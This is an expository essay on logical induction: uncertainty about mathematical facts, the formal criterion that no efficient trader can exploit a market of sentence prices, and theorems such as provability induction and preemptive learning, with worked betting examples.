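# Open questions about logical inductors and the formalization of the logical induction criterion

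## Uncertainty about mathematical facts

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day, while a theorem prover running alongside it slowly produces proofs. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defined logical inductors precisely, described a program that meets the definition, and derived many consequences from it. The paper is about logical uncertainty, which is the state of someone who has all the information needed to settle a question but has not done the reasoning.

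Mathematicians often judge how likely a conjecture is to be true before anyone has proved or refuted it, and they assign probabilities to smaller questions too. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that, before anyone has tried a single divisor, a reasonable probability that some very large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. Yet nothing here is random, since N is either prime or not.

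Garrabrant and colleagues use a computer with one input wire and one output wire to distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. Suppose we know exactly which program the computer runs. If its input depends on a coin toss that we did not see, we are empirically uncertain about the output, and no amount of thinking will remove that uncertainty. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, and we have not worked out the answer, we are logically uncertain. We have nothing left to observe in this case, and thinking alone can and should change our minds.

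### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists three axioms for probabilities over sentences: no probability is negative; every logical truth has probability 1; and if A and B are logically incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities. So if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). This is because B can be true either with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term is at least 0.

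Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then 1+1=2 implies φ, because any implication with a true conclusion is true. A reasoner who respects the inequality P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must get probability 0. Either way, the reasoner cannot give the sensible answer of about 10 percent.

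If φ is true, it is a truth of arithmetic and not of pure logic, but the second axiom still constrains P(φ). A formal theory is a set of axioms, written in a precisely specified language, together with everything that follows from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Peano arithmetic, the standard example of a theory, has axioms for addition and multiplication of the natural numbers and for proof by induction. Working out a digit of π amounts to proving φ, or its negation, from finitely many of these axioms. If φ is true and A is the conjunction of the axioms used to prove it, then "A implies φ" is a truth of pure logic, so P(φ) is at least P(A), and anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit.

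Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the requirement that a reasoner be certain of every logical consequence of what it is certain of. Coherent probabilities, which obey the probability axioms, still allow some mathematical uncertainty, but of the wrong kind. Yuan explains that a coherent reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic can be uncertain only about independent sentences, which the axioms of Peano arithmetic neither prove nor refute. The usual example is the sentence expressing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Such a reasoner cannot be uncertain about a digit of π, because the digit can be computed, even if the computation is long.

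A faster computer would not help in general, because no program can decide for every sentence whether Peano arithmetic proves it. A function is computable if some program returns its value for every input after finitely many steps, with no limit on how many. Polynomial time is a much stricter standard, which requires the number of steps on an input of size n to stay below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 7. In logical induction, n is the number of the day, so a polynomial-time method may take longer each day, but its running time cannot grow exponentially.

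The best-known reason to keep the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti put forward in works published in 1931 and 1937. If a share pays $1 when φ is true and nothing otherwise, someone whose probability for φ is 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell it for 60 cents. If the same person also gives 0.6 to "not φ", a bookie can sell them one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two shares pays, so the person loses 20 cents whether or not φ is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and only people whose probabilities obey the axioms are safe from one.

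But the argument sets too strict a standard, because a bookie can exploit anyone who doesn't know a single logical fact that the bookie knows. If the person prices the digit of π at 10 cents, a bookie who has computed π that far can buy shares if the digit is a 7 and sell them if it is not, with no risk in either case. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shortened version of the 2016 paper, follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in calling this standard implausibly strong.

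The physicist Matt Leifer argued that logical omniscience is a pseudo-problem in a comment on *Stuff That's Happened* (Aaronson, 2016), a blog post in which Scott Aaronson recommended the 2016 paper. On Leifer's reading, the Dutch book argument forbids only bets that the agent *believes* to be sure losses, so a mathematician who has no proof either way may bet on a conjecture without being irrational. Leifer accepts that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) then binds only those who believe that A and B exclude each other. This may well defend the mathematician against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help in choosing a probability. Someone who has not computed the digit could give 97 percent to a 7 and break no rule. Leifer, as a subjective Bayesian, is content with that, but anyone who thinks that 10 percent is a better answer needs a further principle.

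### From Good to the 2016 paper

The difficulty was familiar by the middle of the twentieth century, and the British mathematician I. J. Good met it while building a theory of reasonable degrees of belief. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, considers the proposition that the millionth digit of π is a 7. For betting purposes its probability is naturally about 1/10, but Good admits that his theory, like most others, rules this out. He proposes changing one axiom so that equivalent propositions must have equal probabilities only once "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A contradiction among someone's beliefs then shows that those beliefs are unreasonable *now*, not that they always were. Good also saw that the problem was practical, since chess players and applied mathematicians constantly rely on claims they have not proved. Someone may, for example, assume that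 a sequence is near its limit because its last three terms are close together.

The repair has the same gap as Leifer's reading. The new axiom places no constraint on you until you have seen the equivalence. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about every proposal that merely suspends the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) until a proof arrives. The interesting period is before the proof, when a reasoner suspects a connection but cannot yet establish it.

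Logicians also worked out how to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language. Rudolf Carnap had started with a very small language, with names for individuals, finitely many one-place predicates, and no way to say "for all" or "there is". *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964) removed those restrictions, and the notion of coherence in the 2016 paper descends from that work. It was not a theory of logical uncertainty, however, as *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) makes clear. The language in that paper has an arithmetical part, whose meaning is the same in every possible world, and an empirical part, with predicates such as "toss number n came up heads", whose meaning varies. Every purely arithmetical sentence therefore gets probability 1 if it is true, even if Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, and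 0 if it is false.

Gaifman and Snir identified a tension that has persisted in the subject ever since. They call a probability assignment dogmatic when it gives probability 0 to a consistent sentence, because no later evidence can raise that probability. They prove that less dogmatic assignments must be more complex, in the sense of being harder to define. Marcus Hutter and three co-authors encountered a severe form of this tension in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). Building on Gaifman's work, they asked what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of some others. The distribution they arrived at has many attractive features, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate it.

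Ian Hacking took another approach in his 1967 essay *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He kept the betting argument and looked for weaker forms of the argument and of coherence that a person ignorant of some logic could satisfy. In the same year, Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues find Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but regard their own approach as close to them in spirit. They add a limit on the bookie, an idea partly inspired by Aaronson's 2013 essay, which argues that any account of logical uncertainty must include computational complexity.

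According to MIRI's September 2016 announcement, *New paper*, its researchers could already build a reasoner that noticed relations among provable claims, for instance that a given program cannot output both 3 and 4. They could also build one that noticed statistical regularities, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. To their surprise, the simple methods for these two tasks seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to achieve both at once.

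In outline, the logical induction criterion treats probabilities as market prices and requires only that no polynomial-time betting strategy with bounded risk can make unbounded profits from them. A trader who happens to know the 87,653rd digit of π can make a little money once, but no trader can have an efficient method for beating the prices on digit after digit, because its profits would grow without limit. So if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" has to settle near 10 cents on the dollar. This closes the gap in Good's repair, at least for patterns that show up over a long run of similar questions.

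Aaronson describes "Logical Induction" as 130 pages long, mostly definitions and proofs. When MIRI announced the paper, it warned that there were "undoubtedly still a number of bugs" and gave an address for corrections. The paper's proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, which leaves small steps for a competent reader to fill in. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can fill in a missing step only if it has an explicit method for doing so. Anyone who wants to use one to check a theorem about logical inductors must therefore first spell out the logic, the computability theory and the betting market that the theorem depends on.

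### What its authors left open

Garrabrant and colleagues name three drawbacks of their algorithm in their introduction. It wastes computing resources, and it makes no decisions, not even about what to think about next. Its guarantees also hold only in the limit or asymptotically, that is, for all sufficiently late days, with poor bounds on how late. They later refer to its "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". Logical inductors are not meant for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues compare them with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, an ideal method for predicting observations that no computer can run. Solomonoff's basic recipe of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is nonetheless common in applied statistics, and they hope the ideas behind logical induction will also find practical use.

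The paper also collects seventeen aims that earlier writers had set for good reasoning about logical facts. Its algorithm was designed to meet two of these, computability and resistance to Dutch books in practice. Ten others turn out to follow, which leaves five. One of the ten is calibration, which means that about 30 percent of the claims priced at 30 cents prove true.

Gaifman's condition requires that confidence in a universal claim approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more of its instances. No computable method can satisfy this and also have coherent beliefs in the limit, so logical induction had to drop the condition to be computable.

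The problem of old evidence is a less clear case. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet the explanation counted heavily in favour of general relativity. In standard probability theory it should have counted for nothing, because if the evidence e already has probability 1, then P(T given e) = P(T) for any theory T. In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield showed how logical uncertainty helps. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone and are 50 percent sure of it. A friend points out that setting the height to zero gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the ring's area, but not that your formula yields it. If a correct formula is certain to pass this test, and you gave a 10 percent probability to the formula being wrong but still passing, your confidence rises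 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent. Logical inductors do keep finding new patterns in old data, which Garrabrant and colleagues count as a weak solution. They hold that a strong solution would explain how to invent good theories, whereas a logical inductor finds its "theories" by running through every polynomial-time method.

How to reason about impossible situations is also an open question. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After the theorem was proved in 1994, the strict logical answer became that everything would follow, including 1=2. A logical inductor probably assigns sensible probabilities to such consequences until the proof is found, but "Logical Induction" does not guarantee this, because the probability of the refuted claim goes to 0 and probabilities conditional on it may then behave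 badly. This matters for decisions because a deterministic program that weighs three actions will take only one, so when it considers the other two, it is reasoning about what would happen if its own code had an output that it does not have.

The algorithm plainly misses the remaining two aims, which restate drawbacks from the introduction. First, someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't direct a logical inductor's effort towards it. *Logical Induction* speculates that a separate program might direct the effort, consulting a partly trained inductor about which other facts are relevant. For the second aim, efficiency, the paper suggests an experiment that nobody had tried as of 2016: choose a narrow domain, admit only very fast betting strategies, find approximately stable prices by standard numerical methods, and check whether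 the results respect logical patterns in practice.

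## The logical induction criterion

A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any market that meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues define each of these terms exactly. Several seemingly minor changes to the definitions would allow almost any market to meet the criterion or prevent every market from meeting it.

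### Theorems, worlds and prices

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where D_n represents the theorems proved by day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof at most n characters long. Theorems never drop out of the sequence. If they could, a share that was certain to pay could later become worthless.

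A world W assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence, possibly inconsistently. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and respects the logical connectives (for example, W(not φ) = 1 − W(φ)), and PC(D_n) is the set of these worlds. They don't have to respect any other part of logic from the start, so a plausible world can make "7 is prime" true and "there is a prime number" false until the deductive process supplies an axiom that connects the two. The process therefore has to supply the axioms of first-order logic, which govern "for all" and "there is", along with those of arithmetic.

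Plausible worlds are those that a reader of D_n cannot yet rule out with truth tables. Using only the worlds consistent with Peano arithmetic would create two problems. No program can tell which worlds those are, and a trader who bought a share of an unproved theorem would be credited with a full dollar at once, which would hide the debts it ran up while waiting for the proof. Allowing worlds that ignore the logical connectives would instead constrain share values too little, since a proof of "φ or ψ" would have no bearing on what shares of φ and ψ are worth.

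A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, each of which gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. If P_n(φ) = 0.75, anyone can buy or sell any number of shares of φ on day n for 75 cents each, and a share is worth $1 if φ is true. The prices need not obey the probability axioms. For example, a market can price every sentence at 50 cents forever, though such a market is easy to exploit. No market can price every theorem of Peano arithmetic at $1 and every other sentence lower from the first day, because those prices are not computable.

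### Trades that respond to prices

A useful trading rule might be to buy whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper. To allow such rules, the definition makes the number of shares a function of the prices. The price feature φ*ⁿ is the price of φ on day n. An expressible feature is a formula that combines price features and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, maximum and the safe reciprocal 1/max(1, x). A formula for day n may use prices up to and including that day. For example, max(0, φ*⁶ − ψ*⁷) equals 0.3 if φ costs 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7.

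These operations can be combined to express other useful functions. The minimum of x and y is −max(−x, −y). The formula max(0, min(1, (y − x)/δ)), with δ a small positive number, is a gradual switch that equals 0 when x is at least y, equals 1 when x is below y by δ or more, and changes linearly in between. Ordinary division is excluded because 1/x is unbounded near 0, whereas the safe reciprocal never divides by anything less than 1. All the permitted operations are continuous, so every expressible feature is continuous. Requiring formulas is useful because a program can list all formulas but not all continuous functions. Garrabrant and colleagues call the exact choice of operations "somewhat arbitrary". A proof on paper can use any sensible notation for the formulas, but a proof assistant needs a particular one.

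A trading strategy for day n has the form

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξ_kφ_k, where c = −(ξ₁φ₁*ⁿ + … + ξ_kφ_k*ⁿ).

Each ξ is an expressible feature that gives the number of shares to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. The term c records the cash the trader pays or receives. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, buying three shares of φ and selling two of ψ costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents, so the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Without the cash term, shares would be free, and a trader who took one share of "1+1=2" every day would exploit every market. With it, every trade is worth zero at the day's prices, and it can gain or lose value only in a plausible world where the shares' values differ from their market prices.

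Suppose that on day 5 φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60. One strategy is to buy shares of the cheaper sentence and sell the same number of the more expensive one, where the number of shares equals the price difference in dollars, here 0.2. The trader pays 8 cents and receives 12. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 4 cents whether or not φ is true.

A trader is an infinite sequence T₁, T₂, T₃, … of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program writes out T_n in time polynomial in n. The program only has to write the formulas, not work out the prices that go into them, which may take far longer than polynomial time to compute.

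### What counts as exploitation

The value of a portfolio in a world is its cash plus $1 for each share of a sentence true in that world, with shares sold counting as negative. Write T_i(P) for the trade that results when the market's prices go into the formulas of T_i. A trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

{ W(T₁(P) + … + T_n(P)) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W ∈ PC(D_n) }

is bounded below but not above. The set collects every plausible assessment of the trader's net worth, on every day. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues compress the criterion into one line: for every polynomial-time trader, if the minimum plausible worth is above −∞, the maximum plausible worth is below +∞.

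Both bounds are necessary. Without the lower one, no market could satisfy the criterion as long as the deductive process leaves some sentence φ undecided. Either buying a share of φ every day or selling one every day would make unlimited money in some plausible world, because the price cannot stay close to both $1 and zero. If the criterion instead forbade every risk-free profit, however small, it would require logical omniscience, just as the Dutch book argument does.

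For example, suppose that a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, that a trader buys one share daily, and that the sentence enters the deductive process on day 11. By day 10 the trader has spent $5, and its net worth is +$5 in worlds where the sentence is true and −$5 in worlds where it is false. On day 11 the worlds where the sentence is false are no longer plausible. The trader now holds eleven shares worth $11, for which it has paid $5.50, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. Its net worth never falls below −$5 and has no upper limit, so it exploits the market. It would still do so if the proof took a million days, though it would have to risk about half a million dollars. If the deductive process never settled the sentence, the possible loss would grow without bound and the trader would not exploit the market.

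A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, which costs $5 and gives the portfolio −5 + 10φ + 10ψ. At first the portfolio could be worth −$5, +$5 or +$15, depending on whether neither, one or both sentences are true. Once "φ or ψ" enters the deductive process, every remaining plausible world makes at least one of them true, so the portfolio is worth at least $5. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market, but a definition of exploitation that counted only payouts from proved sentences would miss this profit.

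The third trader makes money on every deal but still does not exploit the market. Suppose the deductive process never proves or disproves φ, and the price of φ swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. The trader buys 10 shares of φ at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on.

| Shares in the batch | Profit on the batch | Lowest plausible worth while holding it |
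|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 | −$4 |
| 100 | $20 | −$38 |
| 1,000 | $200 | −$378 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | −$3,778 |

While the trader holds the second batch, for instance, it has its earlier profit of $2 but has just spent $40, and the shares are worthless if φ is false. The last column has no lower bound, so this trader fails the test. The market is still exploitable, because a more careful trader that never holds more than one share earns 20 cents on each swing and never falls below −40 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader with this kind of budget to prove that a logical inductor's prices converge.

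An odd consequence of the definition is that every market is a logical inductor over an inconsistent deductive process. Once the process contradicts itself, there are no plausible worlds from that day on, so each trader's set of assessments is finite and no trader exploits the market.

### Why trades must be continuous

Let χ be a sentence that amounts to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Peano arithmetic can express such a sentence for each day, because a market is a program and arithmetic can describe what programs do. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers make more than 50 cents a share. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and sellers make at least 50 cents a share. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trader whose rule switches abruptly, buying one share when the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise, will trade at every price.

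If the definition allowed abrupt rules, no market over Peano arithmetic could meet the criterion. The trader could bet on one day's sentence, wait until the deductive process settled it, and then bet on the current day's sentence. It could detect when a sentence had been settled by running a search that advances a little each day. Each settled bet would have earned at least 50 cents, and the one open bet could lose at most 50 cents, so the trader's worth would be bounded below and would grow without limit.

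A continuous trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changes. It might buy max(−1, min(1, 100 × (0.5 − p))) shares of χ, where p is the price of χ. It then buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and trades proportionally less in between. At exactly 50 cents it trades nothing, so the market can set that price without losing anything. χ is then false and a seller would profit, but no continuous rule can sell a whole share at 50 cents and buy a whole share at every price below it.

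The intermediate value theorem implies that if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price between them. The proof that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process uses a version of this fact for many sentences at once. Logical inductors' prices for sentences like χ approach 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as meaning that traders can observe prices only to finite precision.

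### Spoiled days and faster traders

The logical induction criterion does not require a market to have reasonable prices on every day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, the altered market is still a logical inductor. A trader can collect a million shares of "1+1=2" for nothing that day, but its gain from that day is finite, and the old prices return on day 24. The general result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations, is that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is.

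The proof turns a trader T that exploits one market into a trader T′ that exploits the other. T′ uses T's formulas, but wherever a formula refers to a price from before the markets agree, T′ substitutes the price from the market T exploits. Without this substitution, the two traders' trades could differ forever. For example, T might buy as many shares every day as the day-1 price of some sentence, and that price may differ between the two markets. With the substitution, T′ makes exactly the trades that T makes once the markets agree, so the worth of the two traders differs by at most a fixed amount. If the worth of one is bounded below but not above, the same is true of the other.

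The proof assumes that T′ needs only finitely many of these numbers. That is true if each day's list has nonzero prices for only finitely many sentences, as in the 2016 algorithm, but the definition of a market does not require it. Without some such restriction, the theorem is false. For a counterexample, let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents" for a given logical inductor. Suppose we alter only the day-1 prices, so that each later χ_n costs $1 on that day if it is true and nothing if it is false. A program can do this, because it can compute the price that χ_n refers to. A trader can then learn from the day-1 prices whether χ_n is true, and buy or sell it on day n at a price near 50 cents, making about 50 cents per bet. If it waits for each bet to settle before placing the next, it exploits the altered market. Zeroing day 23 remains harmless, because the false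 report is always "zero" and takes no effort to look up. In a proof assistant, the theorem would need a restriction like the one above as an extra hypothesis.

Polynomial time is mostly a convenient choice, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "not crucial to the definition" in their 2017 summary. Many of their traders recalculate all their earlier trades every day. If each day's work takes polynomial time, so does the total for n days. But a trader that needs n² steps on day n would need about n³ to repeat its whole history, so a limit of n² steps would exclude some of the traders on which the proofs rely. A stricter limit gives fewer traders, a weaker criterion and what they call "dumber" inductors that run faster. A looser limit has the reverse effect, and any market that withstands the larger class of traders also withstands the smaller one.

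The limit on traders' computing time cannot be removed entirely, however, because no computable market over Peano arithmetic can withstand every computable trader. A trader with unlimited computing time could run the market's own program to learn the price of χ before trading, then place a fixed order to buy or sell. A fixed order is continuous, so the continuity requirement would not rule it out.

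The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that one can turn a logical inductor into one that withstands exponential-time traders by keeping only the prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2ⁿ). The deductive process skips to the same days. If an exponential-time trader exploited this sparse market, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original by copying its trades on those days and making none on the others. Day 4 of the sparse market is day 65,536 of the original, by which point a polynomial-time trader has ample time to compute the exponential-time trader's day 4 trades, and the margin grows on later days.

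*The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that the average of two logical inductors can fail to be a logical inductor, even though the average of two coherent probability assignments is always coherent. For any logical inductor, the prices of its sentences χ_n approach 50 cents. We can build a second inductor that also withstands traders fast enough to compute the first one's prices. Those traders can work out whether χ_n is true, so the second inductor's price for it approaches $1 if it is true and zero if it is false. The average of the two prices is then near 75 cents when χ_n is true and near 25 cents when it is false. A polynomial-time trader can buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one, making about 25 cents a share without having to compute whether χ_n is true.

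### Dutch books and the problem of constant prices

Under the classical Dutch book argument, a set of probabilities held at one time fails if it allows even one sure loss of any size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives two versions of the axioms that the argument supports. One requires certainty only about truths of propositional logic, the logic of the connectives, and the other requires it about all logical truths. The logical induction criterion applies instead to an infinite history of prices, which fails only if some efficient strategy has bounded risk and unbounded possible gains when trading at those prices.

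Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the classical condition, and in most respects it is. If a logical inductor's prices for φ and "not φ" are both set to zero on day 23, a bookie could buy both for nothing and be certain of a dollar, yet the market remains a logical inductor. But the criterion is stricter in one respect. A Dutch book has to win in every possible world, whereas a trader exploits a market if the trader's worth is unbounded in *some* plausible worlds, which may differ from day to day. As a result, prices that are safe from every Dutch book can still fail the criterion.

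*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a 2018 post by Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, shows that a trader can exploit a market whose prices never change, even if those prices are perfectly coherent. The trader bets on an unknown infinite string of bits about which the axioms imply nothing. It goes through all sentences of the form "the string begins with 0110" in order. Each day it sells what it holds, at the price it paid, and spends $1 on the next sentence, so it never risks more than $1. Exactly one of the 2ᵐ possible beginnings of length m is correct, so the prices of those sentences add up to $1 and at least one costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars. When the trader reaches that sentence, it gets at least 2ᵐ shares, each of which might pay $1. This happens for every m, so the trader's plausible worth has no upper limit and it exploits the market.

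A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit, and these limits, its limiting beliefs P_∞, obey the probability axioms. A reasoner that used them as its prices from the first day would have constant prices of this kind, so it would not meet the criterion. Appel takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, because it constrains how prices approach their limit as well as the limit itself. The post suggests two ways to weaken "exploit". The first would count a trader's unbounded worth only if the set of worlds in which it occurs has positive probability under some suitable measure. The second would require the trader's worth in a world to grow towards infinity and stay high, whereas in the example it sits at −$1 on most days and occasionally jumps.

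A reply to the post sketches why constant prices would still be exploitable under the second proposal. A trader can look for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, and spend 1/2ⁿ dollars on that conjunction for each n. The trader spends at most $1 in total and gets at least one share with each purchase. If all the sentences are true, the trader's worth really does grow to infinity.

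Abram Demski describes a relaxed criterion, "weak logical induction", that permits constant prices, and he credits Sam Eisenstat with most of the work of finding the main proof. The theorem concerns methods that take the history of any deductive process and return prices. According to Demski, a method that meets the relaxed criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. The relaxed criterion would then admit new markets only if they were tailored to one deductive process, which Demski regards as foreknowledge rather than induction. He concludes that the 2016 paper should have defined a logical inductor as a method that works for every deductive process, and he finds the result about constant prices "puzzling but far from damning".

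Demski stated the theorem from memory and said it might need further technical assumptions. The work was unpublished, and he later told a reader that nobody had written it up yet. His description does not define the relaxed criterion exactly, so other researchers cannot check the theorem or use it to decide which version to formalize.

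## Timely learning and calibration

A program could eventually price every theorem correctly by starting all sentences at zero, searching through all possible proofs, and raising a sentence to $1 when it finds a proof of it. But the program would never anticipate a result, as logical inductors do. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues explain informally why logical inductors can do this: if a pattern can be found efficiently and the prices don't reflect it, a trader can use it to make money. The 2016 paper's proofs construct specific traders based on this idea. The proofs concern a logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ, such as Peano arithmetic, whose deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict Γ.

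### Pricing theorems before their proofs arrive

Suppose a program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time. Provability induction is the result that P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1. If Γ instead refutes every sentence in the sequence, the price tends to 0. The program only has to write the sentences, so their proofs can be arbitrarily long.

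Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a very slow program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Γ can't prove this in general. Γ can still prove each instance, "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", because a completed run of prg on input n provides a proof. The instances can also be written down quickly, without running prg. The price of the nth instance on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, even if the run on input n takes until day 2ⁿ or far longer. The price of the general statement never approaches $1, because a logical inductor's limiting price for an unprovable sentence is below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices to the beliefs of G. H. Hardy, who starts to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

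To prove the theorem, suppose it fails. Then for some ε > 0, the price of φ_n on day n is below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share of φ_n on each of those days, and every share would eventually be worth a dollar. But if the proofs arrive slowly, the trader's holdings of unproved sentences could grow without limit, and so could its possible loss.

The trader in the proof avoids this by never holding more than one unproved share in total. On day n it buys

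(1 − u_n) × s_n shares of φ_n,

where u_n is the number of shares it already holds that may still be unproved. The factor s_n is a gradual switch, which equals 0 when φ_n costs 1 − ε/2 or more and equals 1 when it costs 1 − ε or less. The trader has to compute u_n in polynomial time, yet checking with truth tables whether D_m settles a sentence can take exponentially long. So it sets a deadline for its checks, and on day n it treats an old sentence as unproved unless some check has finished within n steps. It may notice a proof late, but it never mistakes an unproved share for a proved one.

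If the trader has bought S shares, it has paid at most (1 − ε/2)S dollars. In every plausible world, all but at most one of those shares are worth $1 each. The trader's net worth is therefore at least (S − 1) − (1 − ε/2)S = εS/2 − 1, which is never below −$1. S grows without limit, because the trader eventually confirms each old purchase and there is always a later day when the price is low. The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

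This trader can be very slow. Suppose that a share of φ_n costs 90 cents on day n and that the proof of φ_n arrives on day 2ⁿ. If the trader buys a share on day 10, it has to wait until at least day 1,024 to buy the next one, and then until about day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. It earns 10 cents each time, which is enough for the argument because the definition of exploitation has no time limit.

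### What "timely" means

A market assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … to the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in a timely manner if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that

|P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for every n > N.

Provability induction guarantees that from some N onward, the price of the nth sentence on day n is good, however far the proofs have fallen behind. The definition puts no bound on N, so the price of "prg(1000) is 0, 1 or 2" need not be sensible on day 1,000 or any other particular day. "Timely" here means relative to the deductive process, and does not imply that a logical inductor learns quickly.

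Matching the nth sentence with the nth day is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes little difference. If a program can generate φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, it can also generate the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences as two separate sequences. Provability induction applies to both, so a logical inductor eventually gets at least two new sentences right per day. The same reasoning works for the sequence whose nth member is φ_{n²}, or φ_{10n³+3}.

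### Prices after day n

The theorem on persistence of knowledge shows that, for large n, an accurate price on day n stays accurate on later days. Suppose that a program can generate the rational numbers p₁, p₂, p₃, … in polynomial time, and that the gap between the limiting price P_∞(φ_n) and p_n tends to 0 as n grows. Then the largest gap between p_n and the price of φ_n, on day n or any later day, also tends to 0.

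Persistence and provability induction both require the correct probabilities to follow a pattern that is easy to compute. The sentences "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, presumably don't meet this condition. In the usual version of the function, Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out in decimal. Γ can decide every one of these sentences, so each limiting price is 0 or 1, but presumably no efficient method can list which prices are 0 and which are 1.

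The theorem called preemptive learning applies even here. For any sequence of sentences that a program can write in polynomial time,

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (highest price of φ_n from day n on),

lim sup P_n(φ_n) = lim sup (lowest price of φ_n from day n on).

The lim inf of a sequence is the lowest value it keeps coming back to, or arbitrarily close to, and the lim sup is the highest. Suppose that, for every n, the nth digit sentence is priced at 10 cents at some point on or after day n, before the deductive process settles it. Its highest price from day n on is then at least 10 cents and its lowest is at most 10 cents, so by preemptive learning the day-n prices must tend to 10 cents. Preemptive learning does not show that the sentences are ever priced at 10 cents, which requires a separate argument about unpredictable sequences. It also doesn't show that each sentence's day-n price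 is near its later peak, since every true digit sentence ends up at $1. When all the φ_n are the same sentence, the lim inf equation shows that the sentence's price converges.

The idea of the proof is that a trader buys φ_n on day n when its price is low and sells it after the price has risen, which makes a profit whether or not φ_n is true. The difficulty is again debt, because if the trader spends $1 every day and gets $2 back for day k's purchase only on day 4k, then by day n it has spent n dollars and received about n/2.

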